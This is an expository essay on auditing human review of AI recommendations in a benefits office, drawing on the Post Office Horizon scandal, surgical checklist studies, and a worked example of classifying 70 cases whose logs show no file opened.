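The benefits office writes the log that an auditor would use to judge it. The British Post Office was in a similar position with Horizon, the accounting software it introduced in its branches in 1999. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office could prosecute the subpostmaster who ran the branch, using its own system's records as evidence.

English law once required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that the computer was working properly. In a 1995 letter to the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, the Post Office said it would struggle to prosecute unless courts presumed computer evidence to be accurate, according to GRIP's *Pressure grows to rethink UK legal stance on computer evidence*. In 1997 the commission recommended repealing the requirement, and the repeal took effect in 2000. Courts then presumed that a computer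 was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from a computer that turned out to be faulty, the Law Gazette reports.

The accused could challenge the presumption in theory, but in practice the Post Office didn't have to prove that Horizon was reliable, and subpostmasters who blamed the software couldn't prove the fault themselves, according to Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age*. In a 2019 civil case, the Post Office had to show for the first time that the system worked, and it "dismally failed", writes the barrister Paul Marshall in *UK government failings on computer evidence risk more miscarriages of justice*. The court found software defects that could cause apparent shortfalls in the accounts.

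A hash chain would not have protected the subpostmasters from these defects, because it would have preserved the false shortfalls exactly as Horizon recorded them. In the benefits office, a reviewer could face the same difficulty if the log shows that they skipped 14 files, and so could a claimant who doubts a log that shows a proper review. Neither can see the error reports for the document store, which the office and its suppliers hold.

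The Ministry of Justice makes the best case for the presumption. According to the New Law Journal, it attributes the miscarriages of justice to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Computer evidence now appears in so many prosecutions, including those for rape and fraud, that changing the law could greatly affect how quickly courts complete cases. The ministry is right that a different burden of proof would not by itself have forced the Post Office to hand over what it knew. But the presumption gave the Post Office less reason to look for faults, because it could win cases without doing so.

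In a submission to the ministry, Probable Futures proposes a compromise. The prosecution would have to show that software-generated evidence is reliable, and the degree of scrutiny would depend on where the technology falls between regulated devices that follow fixed rules and complex probabilistic systems.

The ministry acknowledged the presumption's "limitations" when it asked for evidence on reform in January 2025, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *PO scandal sparks review of computer rules*. In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Lord Beamish complained that the government had put the matter in the "too hard to deal with" category (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). A minister, Lord Stockwood, has since said that work is under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", according to GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal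 presumption on computer evidence*.

An office can decide how far to trust a log in an internal inquiry without waiting for the law. Before using the log against someone, the office should test it with scripted cases and tell that person about its known faults. Logging alone can't solve the underlying problem, because whoever controls the system also decides what it records.

### Reasons and the freedom to disagree

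A log can show that reviewer 12 refused claim 0417, but not why. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a post on an EU discussion forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, many organisations could show that the override took place, but far fewer could show what the clinician saw, what confidence score the AI displayed, or whether the clinician could still have intervened.

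Better logging can supply most of the items on Phiri's list, but the reviewer's actual reason is harder to capture. A text field holds what the reviewer chose to write, which is another attestation. Shiraki, replying to Phiri, warns that people can easily rewrite a rationale to fit the outcome unless the record also states what they were trying to protect. Another commenter, Wehrung, expects AI agents to take over much of the work of collecting evidence about oversight. Shiraki answers that such monitoring can verify that a step took place but can't supply reasons nobody recorded.

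A log also does not show whether the reviewer felt free to disagree. In the Belgian operating room, the team was less likely to start the time-out or complete it thoroughly when the surgeon was more experienced. *Mining the Gap* (Turley and Brindle, 2026) links this finding to the hierarchy among theatre staff and stresses that people need to feel safe speaking up.

Data can sometimes reveal pressure on reviewers not to override the system. If the benefits office records what happens after each override, an auditor may discover that managers reversed 25 of the month's 30 overrides, or that reviewers who override often get the worst shifts. This works only while some reviewers still override the system. If the pressure stops them all, as it may have in the Polish employment offices that prohibited overrides, the auditor has no overrides to trace.

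### A developer's trace and a claimant's question

A claimant whose payment has stopped may ask who looked at the payslip, on what authority, and how to get a mistake corrected. A trace built for debugging typically contains the prompt, the model version, the response time and any error messages, so even hundreds of lines may not contain the answer to any of the claimant's questions.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public research papers, technical documents and other sources on AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed traces of what the agent did. Only six made clear at what point a person or rule could stop the agent, two described recovery from a wrong action, and one described how affected people could challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose sources with a lot of technical detail, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. The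 figures therefore reflect what developers choose to document, which may differ from what they have built.

Better logging removes this limit more fully than the others, because much of the missing information is easy to record. Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each audience its own view of the same record. The claimant's view could state in four lines the decision, the reviewer's authority to make it, the office responsible, and how to challenge it. The developer's view could keep the prompt and the error messages, with the same case number. But a readable record helps the claimant only if somebody has to act on the challenge. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish a log from the procedure that holds an organisation to account, in which the log may be used as evidence.

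### Watching the work

Direct observation is the best way to learn how accurately the log records the work. In the benefits office, someone could sit beside each of the five reviewers for an hour or so, with their agreement, and write down what they open, read and discuss. At six minutes per file, 40 reviews take four hours. The observer then compares the notes with the log. If the log records all 40 reviews correctly, the share of reviews it records incorrectly overall is probably below about 7.5%, at least for the kind of work the observer saw.

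People tend to behave better when they are being watched, which is known as the Hawthorne effect. It matters less for testing the log than for judging the reviewers. If an observer sees a reviewer read a paper letter and the log has no entry for it, the log is incomplete, even if the reviewer was unusually diligent that day. But 40 careful reviews under observation don't show that the same people are careful when nobody is watching. The effect also makes the results from the children's hospital more convincing, since the teams there skipped most of the checklist even with an observer present.

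Continuous recording reduces the effect of being observed, because people get used to it, and it makes large samples possible. *Remote assessment of real world surgical safety checklist performance* covers 7,243 operations at seven North American medical centres. Of these, 98.4% included a time-out, but only 62.3% included a final debriefing. A benefits office would find it hard to justify filming its staff. This is easier in surgery, where a single operation can put a life at risk within minutes, and Møller and colleagues still obtained written consent from patients and staff and switched the system off if anyone refused.

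Observation can also help improve the work. Lagoo and colleagues describe a hospital where teams at first completed 30% of the checklist items and never completed the whole list. The hospital adapted the checklist, ran workshops and gave staff feedback from audits. Teams then completed 96% of the items, and the whole list in 61% of operations.

### Asking about a single case

Observation comes too late for a case decided last month. An interview can still help, because people do admit to false records if the setting is right. In the interviews for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*, most clinicians said teams went through the checklist incompletely and inconsistently, and several said staff marked it as complete when it wasn't. These clinicians were talking to researchers, though, and had less to fear than an employee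 questioned by a manager. The benefits office should therefore choose an interviewer from outside the reviewer's line of management and state beforehand how it will use the answers.

The interviewer should ask the reviewer to describe how they handled the case before showing them the trace, because someone who first sees "no file opened" may build an explanation around it. The most useful answers contain details that the interviewer can check, such as a bank statement that the AI's recommendation didn't mention. Asking what would have happened if the reviewer had granted the claim can also reveal things the log doesn't record, for example that their team leader would have sent it back.

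The main weakness of this method is that reviewers forget. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a month may remember nothing about one of them, so the office should ask within days and shouldn't treat forgetting as an admission that the review wasn't done. It should also ask about some cases whose logs look complete. Otherwise it will learn why some reviews are missing from the log but won't find the ones that were ticked off without being done.

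### An outside auditor with the raw records

An office that observes its own work, interviews its own staff and classifies its own deviations still has a reason to prefer mild explanations. Hospitals have the same problem. Turley and Brindle point out that in ordinary audits, the person who reports compliance often belongs to the team that carried out the checklist and may be under pressure to report a good result.

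An outside auditor can correct for this only with access to the raw records. A monthly summary, or a spreadsheet of cases the office selected, leaves the office in control of the evidence. Auditors should copy the records directly from all three systems, draw the sample themselves, and see the software settings, the error reports and the list of who can change the log. They also need permission to interview reviewers without a manager in the room. The error reports are the easiest of these to forget. In the Horizon cases, no one could tell from the branch accounts alone that the software was producing false shortfalls.

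Outside auditors have limits of their own. They may know little about benefit claims, and the office usually pays them.

### One of the 70 unopened files

Case 0583 is one of the 70 in which the log shows no opening. The AI recommended refusal at 10:12, reviewer 7 recorded a refusal and ticked the box at 11:47, and the notice went out at 15:00.

The first step is for another caseworker to review the claim. That takes six minutes, or seven hours for all 70 claims, and the claimant shouldn't have to wait for the office to work out what went wrong. The result doesn't settle the inquiry, because reviewer 7 may have refused a claim correctly without reading anything.

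The office then collects evidence from outside the original log. The table shows what it might find under each of three explanations.

| Evidence | Justified workaround | Logging fault | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log of the separate archive | Reviewer 7 opened the claimant's documents at 11:38 | No entry | No entry |
| Technical record of the document store's server | No request for the file | A request from reviewer 7's account at 11:41 | No request for the file |
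| Test with a dummy file | The log records the opening | The log misses files read in the preview window | The log records the opening |
| Interview with reviewer 7 | Describes a bank statement and explains that the scan in the official file was unreadable | Describes the bank statement and reading it in the preview window | Says there was no time to look |

**A justified workaround.** Reviewer 7 read the evidence in the archive because the scan was unreadable. The office should accept this only if the archive held the current documents and the reviewer had a reason, beyond habit, that a careful colleague would have shared. It should still record the case as a deviation and note that the review took place. It should also replace the scan and either change the rule or add the archive's log to its checks.

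**A logging fault.** This finding would mean that Reviewer 7 opened the official file and the software failed to record it. The office needs evidence that the reviewer opened the file, such as the server's record of the request. Evidence that the log sometimes fails would only make the case undetermined. If the office reaches this finding, it should append a correction to the log and check whether the preview window explains any of the other 69 cases.

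Every place where reviewer 7 could have read the documents has a working log, none has an entry, and the reviewer confirms that nobody looked. The tick was false, and the claimant didn't get the promised review. This is a breach whatever the cause, but what should happen next depends on the cause. If reviewer 7 had only two minutes per file that day, the office caused the breach by assigning that workload. If there was plenty of time and colleagues with similar caseloads opened their files, the responsibility lies more with the reviewer.

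If Reviewer 7 insists on having read a paper copy that nobody can find, and no other evidence settles the matter, the office should record the case as undetermined. Like the unrecorded invoice checks in Vienna, an undetermined case counts against the organisation but does not justify disciplining the reviewer.

After the follow-up, the 70 cases might consist of 22 workarounds, 30 logging faults, 14 breaches and four undetermined cases. The office should publish all four numbers. If it reported only the 14 breaches, readers would have to trust its judgement on the other 56. The outside auditor should classify a random sample of the 70 without seeing the office's findings, and pay most attention to the workarounds, where the office can most easily excuse its own conduct.
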